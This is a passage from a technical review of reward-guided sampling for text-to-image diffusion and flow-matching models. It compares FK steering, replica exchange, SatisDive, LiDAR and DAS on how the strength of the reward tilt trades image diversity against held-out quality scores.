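| 40 | 99.97% | 1.0 | 99.9% |

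At λ = 10, a particle that leads by 0.2 points at a single check will therefore usually replace all the others. If this happens early, fresh noise still has many steps to separate the copies, but late in sampling the composition is already settled, so the four finished images differ only in detail.

### The sweeps on FLUX and SANA

Zhai and colleagues ran FK steering with four particles on 499 prompts from Pick-a-Pic and returned all four images, as a commercial image generator might. They used FLUX.1-dev and SANA-1.6B, which are flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models. Flow-matching models normally add no noise during sampling, so the team added some at each step to keep copies of a particle from staying identical. They varied λ from 0.5 to 2 with HPS v3 as the target on FLUX.1-dev, and from 0.5 to 40 with ImageReward on SANA-1.6B. By the estimates above, a lead of one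 standard deviation in reward adds between 0.5 and 2 units of log-weight in the first sweep and between 0.25 and 20 in the second, so only the second sweep reaches very strong tilts.

For each λ, they plotted the lowest target score in the batch against batch diversity. They measured diversity as the average distance between all pairs of images in the batch, using DreamSim, a learned distance that imitates human judgments of image similarity. On FLUX.1-dev, the base model had a lowest score of 8.60 and a diversity of 0.66. With FK steering, the lowest score rose to about 8.96 as diversity fell to 0.56, and to 9.54 at the chosen λ of 1.5, where diversity was 0.31. On SANA-1.6B, the base model had a lowest score of 0.41 and a diversity of 0.71. The lowest score rose only to about 0.50 as diversity fell to 0.63, and it reached 1.06 at λ = 10, where diversity was 0.25.

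Zhai and colleagues also computed two held-out scores at the chosen settings, and they repeated the comparison with other targets, prompts and base models. They used 3,200 prompts from HPDv2, the prompt collection that accompanies HPS v2. Each table cell gives the base model's value, then the value under FK steering.

| Base model, target and prompts | λ | DreamSim diversity | Lowest target score in batch | Other held-out score | Held-out PickScore |
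|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, HPS v3, Pick-a-Pic | 1.5 | 0.66 → 0.31 | 8.60 → 9.54 | ImageReward 1.02 → 1.09 | 22.28 → 22.37 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPS v3, HPDv2 | 1.5 | 0.66 → 0.20 | 12.34 → 13.44 | ImageReward 1.11 → 1.17 | 22.73 → 22.79 |
| FLUX.1-dev, ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic | 10 | 0.66 → 0.23 | 0.68 → 1.16 | HPS v3 9.65 → 9.74 | 22.28 → 22.38 |
| SANA-1.6B, ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic | 10 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 0.41 → 1.06 | HPS v3 7.53 → 7.98 | 21.93 → 22.06 |
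| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic | 10 | 0.89 → 0.49 | −0.62 → 0.35 | HPS v3 5.77 → 6.71 | 20.48 → 20.78 |

In every row of the table, diversity fell sharply and both held-out scores rose. The gains are small. On PickScore's own calibration, a lead of 0.1 points means a person would prefer the steered image about 52 or 53 times in 100, and the largest gain in the table, 0.30 points, corresponds to 57 in 100. Realism barely changed. The distance between the generated images and real photographs, measured by CMMD, was 0.87 for the base FLUX.1-dev and 0.88 with FK steering.

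So at these settings, diversity was already gone but no measure of quality had fallen. It is unknown whether quality falls at higher λ. Zhai and colleagues computed held-out scores only at the chosen settings, so they could have missed a decline between λ = 10 and λ = 40 on SANA-1.6B. They also used only automatic checks of quality.

A batch can also score high on DreamSim diversity because some of its images are bad. NegToMe, a method that pushes the images in a batch apart without using any score, raised diversity on FLUX.1-dev to 0.89 but lowered PickScore to 21.49, well below the base model's. On SANA-1.6B, one of its images for a prompt about a car was nearly black. Adding NegToMe to FK steering recovered little diversity (from 0.31 to 0.36) and brought both held-out scores below the base model's.

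### Duplicate particles and a narrower target

The tilted distribution is less diverse by design, but FK steering loses additional diversity by copying particles, which is a defect of the sampler.

Zhai and colleagues proved that, as λ grows, the chance that resampling keeps only copies of the best particle approaches 1. If the K particles at one resampling step are held fixed and the best leads another by a gap g in score, the ratio of the other particle's weight to the best one's is proportional to exp(−λ·g). This ratio shrinks to zero as λ grows, so the best particle's share s of the total weight approaches 1. On average, K·(1 − s) of the survivors are copies of other particles. The chance that any other particle survives can't exceed that average, so it also shrinks to zero. In the four-particle example at λ = 10, this bound is 50% and the true chance is 41%. The proof covers all the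 common resampling schemes and requires only that one particle score higher than the rest, by any margin and regardless of its image quality.

Perfect sampling has no such effect at any finite λ. Four perfect samples from p_λ would be independent and would resemble each other only as far as p_λ itself had narrowed. FK steering samples perfectly only with infinitely many particles. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* that the number of particles needed can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the starting distribution and the target. They also give a lower bound on that divergence. If one noise sample in 1,000 leads to a high-scoring region and the tilt places 90% of the probability there, the KL divergence is at least 5.9 nats, which calls for several hundred particles.

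If we again assume that scores are normally distributed, the KL divergence in the sweeps above is roughly (λσ)²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. On FLUX.1-dev at λ = 1.5 it is about 1.2 nats, for which a handful of particles might be enough. On SANA-1.6B at λ = 10 it is nearly 12 nats, which would require more than 100,000 particles. The SANA-1.6B estimate is probably too high, because ImageReward scores cluster toward the top of their range, but four particles are certainly too few.

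FK steering fell short of its target even in the easier case. If scores are normally distributed, tilting by λ = 1.5 should raise the mean HPS v3 score on FLUX.1-dev by about 1.5 points, from 9.65 to around 11.2. Zhai and colleagues measured 10.07, which is less than the 10.7 expected from generating four images and keeping the best. FK steering selects particles using blurry predictions made midway through sampling, and it often copies one that would not have had the highest final score.

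FK steering's images therefore gained less score than the tilt should have produced and lost far more diversity than that gain required. In a brute-force search on FLUX.1-dev, the experimenters started from 128 candidates per prompt and pruned them by HPS v3 score down to four. Those four had a mean score of 10.20, higher than FK steering's, and a diversity of 0.65, almost the same as the base model's. The search uses much more computation, but it shows that FLUX.1-dev can produce varied images at that score level.

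Changing only the rule for copying particles also changes diversity. VASR, a particle sampler from 2026, redirects duplicate selections to the highest-scoring particle. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward, it had a diversity of 0.36, compared with 0.54 for a "soft" version without the redirection. However, the redirection also raised the lowest score from 0.16 to 0.62. On FLUX.1-dev and SANA-1.6B, diversity fell to about 0.05 for VASR and to that level or lower for DAS, and the four images were nearly identical.

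Kim, Shin and colleagues saw the same collapse in their runs of FK-style resampling on Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they resampled every 20 denoising steps, four particles produced nearly identical images. Resampling only when the weights had become uneven raised diversity, measured with CLIP embeddings, from 0.090 to 0.156, still far below what their own method achieved.

A simple experiment could measure the two effects separately. A user could run FK steering four times from unrelated noise and keep one image from each run, so that no two images shared an ancestor. The difference in diversity between these images and an ordinary batch would be the diversity lost to copying. Repeating this with increasing numbers of particles per run would show how much the target itself had narrowed.

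### Replica exchange

Replica exchange involves no resampling. Oh and colleagues use it to find good starting noise for a particle sampler. Before denoising begins, they run several chains side by side, each making small random changes to its own noise, and they score the image that the model predicts from that noise. The "cold" chain aims for the full tilt λ, and "hotter" chains aim for weaker tilts such as λ/2, λ/4 and λ/8, which leave them freer to wander. Every few steps, neighbouring chains propose to swap their current states. For a cold chain at temperature T₁ with score r₁ and a hotter one at T₂ with score r₂, the sampler accepts the swap with probability

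min(1, exp[λ·(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)·(r₂ − r₁)])

If the hotter chain holds a higher-scoring image, the swap is always accepted. With λ = 10 and temperatures of 1 and 2, a swap is accepted 61% of the time if the hotter chain's image scores 0.1 points lower, and 0.7% of the time if it scores a full point lower. Accepting some lower-scoring images keeps the cold chain sampling from its tilted distribution, since otherwise it would climb to the highest score it could find. A swap moves states between chains without deleting any, so swapping itself never fills a batch with copies.

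CREPE, a sampler by Jiajun He and colleagues, applies replica exchange to the whole denoising process. Zhai and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 64 noise levels and 200 rounds of exchange. They tilted sampling toward ImageReward at two strengths, λ = 10 and λ = 100, and kept four images from fixed points late in the run, without selecting them by score.

| Sampler on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DreamSim diversity | Lowest ImageReward in batch | Share of images above the base model's median |
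|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.89 | −0.62 | 50% |
| CREPE, λ = 10 | 0.761 | −0.33 | 53% |
| CREPE, λ = 100 | 0.753 | 0.07 | 66% |
| FK steering, λ = 10 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 72% |

A tenfold increase in λ raised CREPE's mean ImageReward from 0.20 to 0.52 and changed its diversity by less than the margin of error. This is the clearest case of a much stronger nominal tilt causing no measurable loss of diversity.

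At λ = 10, CREPE put 53% of its images above the base model's median and FK steering put 72% there. Both were aiming for the same distribution, so at least one of them missed it. CREPE's 53% is very low, given that this tilt multiplies an image's relative weight by 22,000 for each one-point lead, so 200 rounds were probably too few to reach the target. Some of its diversity therefore comes from a weaker effective tilt, and the results don't establish that the tilted distribution itself barely narrows between λ = 10 and λ = 100. The comparison also can't show whether image quality changed, because it includes no held-out scores for CREPE.

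### A reward floor in place of a tilt

Exponential tilting always prefers a higher score, however high the score already is. Zhai and colleagues propose to ask instead that every image reach a minimum score, or reward floor, ρ, and to give no credit beyond it. The ideal distribution is then the base model restricted to images that pass:

p_ρ(x) = p(x)/P(r ≥ ρ) if r(x) ≥ ρ, and 0 otherwise

where P(r ≥ ρ) is the share of the base model's images that pass. Among all distributions that always meet the floor, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, because any such distribution q satisfies

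KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_ρ) − log P(r ≥ ρ)

and the first term on the right is zero only when q equals p_ρ. The cost is easy to read off. A floor at the median score costs log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a floor that only the top quarter of images pass costs 1.39 nats.

A floor on the score can let through far fewer exploits than a tilt with the same KL divergence. In the three-kind example of the previous section, a floor at a score of 1 removes the ordinary images and keeps the good images and the exploits in their original proportions, 99 to 1. Mean true quality rises from 0.10 to 0.97, at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. At the same KL divergence, a tilt fills a quarter of the samples with exploits, and mean quality is back to where it started. But a floor at 1.5 would keep only exploits, and mean quality would drop to −2.

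The researchers also prove that raising the floor traces the best possible trade-off between guaranteed score and diversity. The proof assumes that removing images from a distribution always makes it less diverse. This assumption fails for average pairwise distance, the diversity measure used in the DreamSim experiments, because removing a large group of similar images can raise it. So the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that the measured trade-off is the best possible.

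The practical sampler, SatisDive, only approximates a floor on the score. At each update it scores the midway guesses at the final images and sets a cutoff at the best score in the batch minus a tolerance Δ, so a smaller Δ is stricter. It then moves every particle along the gradient of two penalties, one for scores below the cutoff and one for too much similarity among the batch's better images. In the second half of the run, if a particle is below the cutoff and improving too slowly to reach it, SatisDive replaces it with a copy of a randomly chosen particle above the cutoff.

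Over the range of diversity that both methods covered, SatisDive always had the higher lowest score, by up to 0.43 HPS v3 points on FLUX.1-dev and up to 0.70 ImageReward points on SANA-1.6B. It is slower, at 61 seconds per prompt on FLUX.1-dev against 38 for FK steering. The SANA-1.6B results include held-out scores at three values of Δ:

| Sampler on SANA-1.6B | Mean ImageReward (target) | DreamSim diversity | Held-out HPS v3 | Held-out PickScore |
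|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.91 | 0.71 | 7.53 | 21.93 |
| SatisDive, Δ = 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.66 | 7.63 | 21.92 |
| SatisDive, Δ = 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.63 | 7.67 | 21.95 |
| SatisDive, Δ = 0.3 | 1.39 | 0.59 | 7.74 | 21.97 |
| FK steering, λ = 10 | 1.18 | 0.25 | 7.98 | 22.06 |

As Δ shrinks, the target and both held-out scores rise together, so this short curve shows no over-optimization of quality. Three settings on Stable Diffusion 1.5 show the same pattern. But the claim that SatisDive is better at every level of diversity rests on the target score alone, and the last row complicates it. SatisDive at Δ = 0.3 gained nearly twice as much as FK steering on the target but less than half as much on HPS v3. One likely reason is that SatisDive follows the scorer's gradient, which can raise that score through small changes that don't raise others, while FK steering can only choose among images that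 the base model made. FK steering also has better held-out scores on FLUX.1-dev, by smaller margins, although SatisDive's images were slightly closer to real photographs by CMMD (0.81 against 0.88).

Removing parts of SatisDive also helps explain why FK steering loses so much diversity. Without its diversity penalty, SatisDive on FLUX.1-dev matched FK steering's mean HPS v3 score of 10.07 and came within 0.02 points of its held-out scores, but its diversity was 0.54, against 0.31 for FK steering. About two-thirds of FK steering's diversity loss was therefore unnecessary to reach that score, even with neither sampler explicitly promoting diversity. The samplers differ mainly in how they copy particles, since SatisDive replaces only those that lag behind, and only near the end, while FK steering redraws the whole batch.

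Most of SatisDive's score gain on FLUX.1-dev still came from copying particles. Without replacement, its mean score fell back to the base model's 9.65 and its diversity returned to 0.68. The full run made 521 replacements across 314 of the 499 prompts. The discarded particles had an average score of 8.49, and their replacements averaged 10.87. The finished images from a copy and its source had an average DreamSim distance of 0.195, compared with 0.66 for unrelated images, so copies made late in sampling drifted apart only slightly.

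### The lookahead sweep

Kim, Shin and colleagues raised λ in their sampler, LiDAR, with ImageReward as the target. LiDAR uses neither resampling nor the scorer's gradient. It first makes a set of rough "lookahead" images for the prompt, typically 50, with a sampler that takes only a few steps. It scores these images, then runs the base model normally while pulling the image-in-progress toward the high-scoring ones and away from the low-scoring ones.

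The strength of the pull comes from two sets of weights over the lookahead images x₁, …, x_n. For an image-in-progress x at noise level σ, they are

wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) and vᵢ ∝ exp(λ·r(xᵢ) − ‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

The first set estimates which of the lookahead images x is heading toward, and the second tilts that estimate by the score. The sampler multiplies Σ(vᵢ − wᵢ)·xᵢ/σ² by a separate guidance scale and adds the result to the base model's direction.

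On Stable Diffusion 1.5, larger values of λ improved ImageReward and the three checks: CLIP similarity to the prompt, HPS, and GenEval, which uses object detectors to test whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Diversity fell slightly. Kim, Shin and colleagues therefore chose λ = 5,000, far higher than any other value in the conversion table. With 50 lookahead images, the default configuration raised ImageReward from about 0 to 0.38, HPS from 0.263 to 0.276 and GenEval from 0.426 to 0.478.

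An exact tilt of that size would be extreme, since a lead of 0.01 points would multiply an image's odds by e⁵⁰. LiDAR can't tilt nearly that far. Once λ is large enough, all the weight falls on the best lookahead image, and raising λ further changes nothing. With 50 lookahead images, the strongest possible tilt is to pick the best of 50, which is 2.9 nats from the base model by the best-of-n formula. The lack of a decline at λ = 5,000 is therefore weak evidence about strong tilts. An exploit that turns up once in a thousand images will be absent from 95% of lookahead sets, and the sampler has no gradient to guide it to one.

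The separate guidance scale can push further because it multiplies the whole pull. Across scales from 0.5 to 17.5, CLIP similarity and HPS rose along with ImageReward. Ordinary reward guidance also raised ImageReward over the same range, but HPS fell. On Stable Diffusion, LiDAR also leaves the last part of each run to the base model alone, which may help repair any damage from the pull.

### Scorers that the sweeps leave out

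The λ sweeps above targeted only HPS v3 and ImageReward. None targeted the LAION aesthetic predictor or HPS v2, and PickScore was used only as a held-out check.

Yoon and colleagues compared six particle samplers using the aesthetic predictor as the reward, each at one setting and with the same amount of computation. They ran the samplers on FLUX with simple prompts such as "Tiger" and "Rabbit". Mean aesthetic scores ranged from 6.85 to 7.01, and held-out ImageReward from 1.10 to 1.17. Ψ-Sampler, which spends half its computation on finding promising starting noise, scored highest on both. The samplers differ in how well they search, not in how strongly they tilt, so their scores can't be used as a Goodhart curve. One-word prompts also make prompt fidelity an easy test to pass, since a picture of a tiger can change a great deal and still show a tiger. Longer prompts with several objects and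 attributes would be a much harder test.

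## Gradient-guided particle sampling and the conflicting results on DAS

FK steering can only choose among images that the base model generates. Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS) also moves each particle along the scorer's gradient, so a few particles can reach much higher scores. Kim and colleagues, who introduced DAS, found that it raised held-out scores along with the target and kept the images varied. Zhai and colleagues later ran it on the same base model with a different target and a stronger tilt. Held-out scores collapsed, and the four images in each batch were nearly identical. The disagreement about diversity probably comes from how the two groups measured it. The disagreement about quality could come from the target scorer, the tilt strength or both, because Zhai and colleagues changed both.

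### One denoising step

DAS targets the tilted distribution p_λ, with λ = 1/α. It increases the tilt gradually, using τλ in place of λ, where the tempering fraction τ rises from 0 to 1 over the run. DAS starts several particles from pure noise and performs five operations at every denoising step.

1. It computes the midway guess x̂₀ for each particle xₜ and scores it. Call this score r̂(xₜ).
2. It computes the gradient ∇r̂(xₜ), the direction in which a small change to xₜ would raise that score fastest. This means working backwards through both the scorer and the diffusion network.
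3. It proposes the next state. The base model would draw xₜ₋₁ from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². DAS keeps the variance but moves the mean to μ + σ²·τₜ₋₁·λ·∇r̂(xₜ).
4. It multiplies the particle's weight by [p(xₜ₋₁)/m(xₜ₋₁)]·exp(τₜ₋₁·λ·r̂(xₜ₋₁) − τₜ·λ·r̂(xₜ)), where p is the base model's density for this step and m is the shifted one.
5. If the weights have become too uneven, it resamples the particles as FK steering does.

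The shift in the third operation comes from a short calculation. For a given xₜ, the proposal whose weights vary least has a density proportional to

exp(−‖x − μ‖²/2σ² + τₜ₋₁·λ·r̂(x))

DAS approximates r̂ linearly around xₜ. Multiplying a normal density by exp(g·x) shifts its mean by σ²g without changing its shape, and here g is τₜ₋₁·λ·∇r̂(xₜ).

The weight depends on both the rise in score and how probable the move is under the base model. Suppose the gradient shifts a particle by one standard deviation of the step's noise, the particle lands at the centre of its shifted distribution, and τ hardly changes. The ratio p/m is then exp(−0.5), or 0.61. If the score rises by the amount expected from the gradient, the second factor is e and the weight grows by a factor of 1.65. If the score doesn't rise at all, the weight falls to 0.61 times its old value, and resampling will probably drop the particle.

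These weights only compare particles with each other. If the gradient carries every particle into a region of bad images, all their weights fall together and there are no better ones for resampling to copy. With a single particle, the weights have no effect and DAS reduces to plain reward guidance. Kim and colleagues proved that weighted averages over DAS's output converge to those of p_λ, but only as the number of particles goes to infinity. The proof also assumes that the gradient of r̂ stays bounded, which they found to hold in practice unless α is extremely small. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), which adapts DAS to steer images away from unwanted content, relies on the same infinite-particle limit.

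### How a gradient reaches rare images

A simplified calculation shows how much further a gradient can move an image than selection can. Suppose the score depends on the image's total movement in one direction over 100 denoising steps, and at each step the base model's noise moves the image in that direction by an independent random amount with standard deviation 1. The total movement then has a standard deviation of 10.

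With four particles and five evenly spaced checks, FK steering gains an average of 4.6 units per check, or 1.03 standard deviations of the movement between checks. The total is 23 units, or 2.3 standard deviations, which the base model reaches by chance about once in 90 runs. A gradient that shifts every step by half a standard deviation moves the image 50 units, or 5 standard deviations, which the base model would reach about once in 3.5 million runs. In this simplified picture, more frequent checks would let selection move the image further, but real midway guesses barely differ after one step, and frequent copying soon leaves the whole batch with one ancestor.

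Yoon and colleagues make the related point that particles drawn from plain noise at the start of the run cover the high-scoring regions poorly. Selection then has few good particles to choose from, while a gradient can still move particles toward those regions.

The push that does this is tiny at each step. Stable Diffusion 1.5 denoises a latent of 16,384 numbers, so the random noise added at a step has a length of about 128 standard deviations. A shift of half a standard deviation is 0.4% of that. The shifts add up across steps because they keep pointing the same way, while the noise mostly cancels out.

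The same accumulation can produce patterns that raise the score but mean nothing to a person. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes over-optimization in fine-tuned models partly to brittle gradients from the reward model. DAS uses the same kind of gradient during sampling.

### Choosing α without publishing the curve

Kim and colleagues call α the main parameter to tune and describe a two-stage grid search. With 100 denoising steps and four particles, they try α = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, then compare the best of these with 0.3, 0.5, 3 and 5 times its value. As a guide, they suggest that the gradient's push should be between one-fifth and five times the length of the push in classifier guidance, an older method that steers with a classifier's gradient. That range allows a 25-fold difference in α.

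The search ran DAS at eight values of α and selected 0.01 for the LAION aesthetic predictor and 0.0001 for PickScore, which has a small scale. Eight values would be enough for a Goodhart curve if each run also had held-out scores. But the published results cover only the chosen value for each target, and the recipe doesn't define "best". Readers therefore can't tell whether quality was still improving at the chosen α or had already begun to fall.

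This matters because the argument for DAS doesn't depend on any particular α. Kim and colleagues argue in their conference slides that fine-tuning over-optimizes because it settles on a few high-scoring kinds of image, and that DAS avoids this by sampling the tilted distribution directly. But the tilted distribution can itself be over-optimized, as in the three-kind example, and a sampler that removes all sampling error still doesn't correct the scorer's errors.

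One experiment comes close to a sweep. Kim and colleagues steered toward a mixture of two scores,

w·(aesthetic score) + (1 − w)·20·(CLIPScore)

where CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. They held α at 0.005 and tried seven values of w from 0 to 1, so the tilt on the aesthetic score was 200w. For the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog", DAS reliably drew the dog only at weights below 0.9. Between w = 0.7 and w = 0.9 the aesthetic tilt rises from 140 to 180, while the tilt on CLIPScore falls from 1,200 to 400. The missing dog therefore says more about removing the counterweight than about strengthening the aesthetic tilt, and it is a single prompt.

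They also ran DAS with α = 0.005 on an aesthetic target alone, using at most 1,024 queries to the aesthetic predictor. A small substitute network, trained on the predictor's scores, guided the sampling. The images averaged about 6.75 on the real predictor and 1.26 on ImageReward, which was held out. Images sampled with a nominal tilt of 1/α = 200 toward an aesthetic score can therefore still get a high held-out score, at least when the prompts are simple and a substitute network guides the sampling.

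### The tempering experiment

Tempering makes a large difference to whether DAS produces good images. Kim and colleagues set the fraction after n steps to

τ = (1 + γ)ⁿ − 1

up to a maximum of 1. With γ = 0.008, τ is 0.08 after 10 steps and 0.49 after 50, and it reaches 1 after about 90. With γ = 0.024 it reaches 1 after about 30. They also tried an adaptive schedule, which raises τ at each step by as much as a chosen effective sample size allows.

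They compared all three tempering schedules against no tempering, with 1 to 32 particles, using the aesthetic predictor as the target and ImageReward as the held-out score. Without tempering, ImageReward stayed low even with 32 particles, and the latents moved further from the region ordinary images occupy. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough for high aesthetic and ImageReward scores under any of the schedules.

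The likely reason is that the blurry midway guess gives a poor gradient in the early steps. The noise is also largest then, and the gradient's push grows with the noise variance. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) describes the tempering in DAS as a way to reduce the bias from these inaccurate early estimates. According to Oh and colleagues, tempering is the only difference between DAS and twisted diffusion sampling, an earlier method that already combined shifted proposals with resampling.

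Kim and colleagues describe the failure without tempering as over-optimization, but it can't be a property of the tilted distribution. Tempering changes the intermediate distributions but not the final one, since τ ends at 1 in every version. With enough particles, all the versions would draw images from the same distribution. The low ImageReward is therefore a sampling error that looks just like over-optimization in a plot of the target score against a held-out score.

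The theoretical support for tempering is weaker than the experimental support. Kim and colleagues proved that tempering never increases an upper bound on the sampler's variance. But tempering may leave the bound unchanged, and the bound contains a factor of roughly exp(2R/α) or more, where R is the range of the scores. For the aesthetic predictor at α = 0.01, a range of one point makes that factor e²⁰⁰, so the bound is too loose to predict how 16 particles will behave.

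### The original PickScore result

With PickScore as the target, DAS improved every score Kim and colleagues measured. They used HPDv2 prompts, with 16 particles on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only four on the larger SDXL. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, averaged over pairs of images. CLIP entropy measures how spread out the images' CLIP embeddings are. Each cell gives the base model's value, then the DAS value.

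| Measure | Role | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | target | 0.220 → 0.256 | 0.225 → 0.255 |
| HPS v2 | held-out | 0.284 → 0.303 | 0.285 → 0.306 |
| ImageReward | held-out | 0.41 → 1.06 | 0.82 → 1.40 |
| LPIPS | diversity | 0.662 → 0.647 | 0.568 → 0.608 |
| CLIP entropy | diversity | 46.0 → 46.0 | 46.1 → 46.1 |

The PickScore gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 equals 3.6 points on the large scale. By PickScore's calibration, people would prefer the steered image 97% of the time, but that calibration is least reliable for images optimized to raise PickScore. The gain of 0.65 in held-out ImageReward is better evidence. Scores from two held-out scorers with different backbones both rose, so the improvement isn't just an exploit of PickScore's weights.

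Each column has only two points, the base model and one tilt strength, so the results show that λ = 100 on the large scale can improve held-out scores, but not what happens at 30 or 300. Kim and colleagues show sample images for six kinds of prompt, such as colours, counts and unusual scenes, but no human ratings. They also report that DAS compares well with fine-tuned models.

### The rerun

Zhai and colleagues used DAS as a baseline for SatisDive. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 they targeted ImageReward with α = 0.001, so λ = 1,000. They describe these as DAS's published settings for that base model, although the DAS paper lists no α for ImageReward. The table gives the base model's value followed by DAS's. The third column is the share of images that score above the base model's median on the target.

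| Base model, target and particles | λ | Share above median | DreamSim diversity | Other held-out score | Held-out PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward, 4 | 1,000 | 0.50 → 0.84 | 0.89 → 0.04 | HPS v3 5.77 → −4.01 | 20.48 → 18.29 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward, 16 | 1,000 | 0.50 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.04 | HPS v3 5.74 → −3.48 | 20.49 → 18.37 |
| SANA-1.6B, ImageReward, 4 | 200 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.02 | HPS v3 7.53 → 7.72 | 21.93 → 21.93 |
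| FLUX.1-dev, ImageReward, 4 | 200 | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.66 → 0.05 | HPS v3 9.65 → 9.75 | 22.28 → 22.35 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPS v3, 4 | 10 | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.06 | ImageReward 1.02 → 1.09 | 22.28 → 22.38 |

In the first row, DAS had the highest share above the median of any sampler tested, but by far the worst held-out scores among the methods that steer by reward alone. Its average HPS v3 score of −4.01 is well below that of the worst generator Ma and colleagues tested, which averaged −0.24 on other prompts. Its 2.19-point drop in PickScore means people would choose the steered image only about 10% of the time. These two held-out scorers have very different backbones, so their agreement is strong evidence of a real decline in quality. With 16 particles, DAS lost even its lead on the target. FK steering had 88% of its images above the median, and their mean HPS v3 score was 7.25.

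On FLUX.1-dev and SANA-1.6B, diversity collapsed just as completely, but the held-out scores stayed level or rose slightly, and the target scores rose only a little. The mean HPS v3 score on FLUX.1-dev went from 9.65 to 10.26, short of the 10.7 expected from picking the best of four. The gradient seems to have changed these images very little, and resampling mostly copied one ordinary image four times.

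One possible reason is that the gradient shifts samples in proportion to the noise variance. The flow-matching models ran with a modest amount of added noise for 28 or 20 steps, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 ran with the full usual noise for 100. If so, the FLUX.1-dev and SANA-1.6B results don't test what happens when a gradient moves images far.

Zhai and colleagues also tested whether DAS loses diversity because it keeps pushing images toward higher scores after they are good. They replaced the score r with min(r, 1.19) in both the gradient and the weights, where 1.19 is the base model's median ImageReward on SANA-1.6B. Diversity rose only from 0.016 to 0.066. The share of images above 1.19 changed from 0.60 to 0.58, which is within the margin of error.

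A cap only affects images that score above it, and about 40% of DAS's finished images never did. Predictions of the final image made early in sampling score even lower, so the cap doesn't weaken selection among particles during the steps when copying them does the most damage. At λ = 200, once tempering is complete, scoring 0.02 points higher than another particle multiplies a particle's relative weight by 55 if both are below the cap. The test covered only SANA-1.6B, where held-out scores hadn't fallen, so we can't tell from it whether a cap would have protected image quality on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

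### Which explanations survive

The original experiment and the rerun had a good deal in common, which rules out some explanations.

| | Original experiment | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Denoising steps and γ | 100 and 0.008 | 100 and 0.008 |
| Particles | 16 | 4 or 16 |
| Prompts | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic |
| Target | PickScore | ImageReward |
| λ | 100 on PickScore's large scale | 1,000 |
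| Held-out scores | HPS v2, ImageReward | HPS v3, PickScore |
| Diversity | LPIPS, CLIP entropy | DreamSim and LPIPS within one batch |

The collapse was almost as bad with 16 particles as with four, so the number of particles isn't the cause. The tempering schedule isn't the cause either, unless the two implementations differ. The choice of held-out scorers doesn't explain the decline, since PickScore showed it as clearly as the newer HPS v3. But neither study used HPS v3 to score the original PickScore-steered images, so a milder decline there could have gone unnoticed.

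Differences in how the groups measured diversity can explain that part of the conflict. Zhai and colleagues compared the images within one batch and found that LPIPS fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Kim and colleagues found that LPIPS changed from 0.662 to 0.647, but they don't state whether their images came from one batch of particles or from separate runs. If they kept one image from each of several runs, copying within a run would not have affected their figure. If they compared particles from the same batch, resampling must have been far gentler than in the rerun.

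The two groups' results on toy examples conflict in the same way. In Kim and colleagues' two-dimensional test, DAS found every cluster of the target distribution. Zhai and colleagues built a grid of 49 clusters, 16 of them high-scoring, and drew samples in batches of four. Over 200 batches, DAS's worst score was higher than any other sampler's, but its samples were the least diverse. In the batch they illustrate, all four points lie in one cluster. Both results make sense if each run settles in a single cluster that varies between runs.

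Differences in how diversity is measured can't explain the fall in held-out scores, though, because four copies of a good image have the same average score as the original. The conflicting quality results must have another cause, and the two main candidates are the target scorer and the tilt strength.

ImageReward's gradient doesn't ruin images by itself. SatisDive follows the same gradient on the same base model, and its held-out HPS v3 scores were 6.24 to 6.57, above the base model's 5.77. But it applies the gradient at only five steps and limits each push to about a fifth of the latent's typical length. ImageReward might still be easier to exploit than PickScore under a strong, continuous push, but showing that would require a run at matched strength.

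The tilt was much stronger in the rerun. The base model's lowest ImageReward averaged −0.62 in batches of four and −1.19 in batches of 16. If scores for one prompt are roughly normal, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 0.77. An image that scores one standard deviation above another therefore gets 770 more units of log-weight at λ = 1,000, compared with 7.7 for FK steering at λ = 10 in the same table. The original PickScore run would match 770 only if PickScore varied by 7.7 points among images for one prompt, which is more than twice DAS's entire gain.

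Tempering offers little protection at that strength. After two of the 100 steps, the fraction τ is 0.016 and the applied tilt is already 16, more than FK steering's full strength. After ten steps the tilt is 83, while the midway guess is still blurry. In the original run, the tilt would have been about 8 per PickScore point by then.

The rerun's comparison between DAS and FK steering therefore combines two changes, a gradient and a hundredfold increase in λ, so it can't show that gradient guidance does more harm than selection at equal strength. The milder results at λ = 200 are consistent with tilt strength causing the collapse, but those runs also used other base models, fewer steps and less noise. Tilt strength is the better-supported explanation, though the scorer may also have contributed.

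DAS also probably did not reach its target distribution in the rerun. By the estimate above, keeping the best of 16 ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 would give an ImageReward near 1.5, or somewhat less because scores bunch up near the top of the range. An exact tilt at λ = 1,000 should score well above that, but the lowest-scoring of DAS's 16 nearly identical images averaged only 1.20. The sampler therefore probably caused the images with an HPS v3 score near −4, and an exact sampler at the same λ might have produced better ones.

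## Searching over more samples: best-of-N and particle budgets as a substitute for tilt strength

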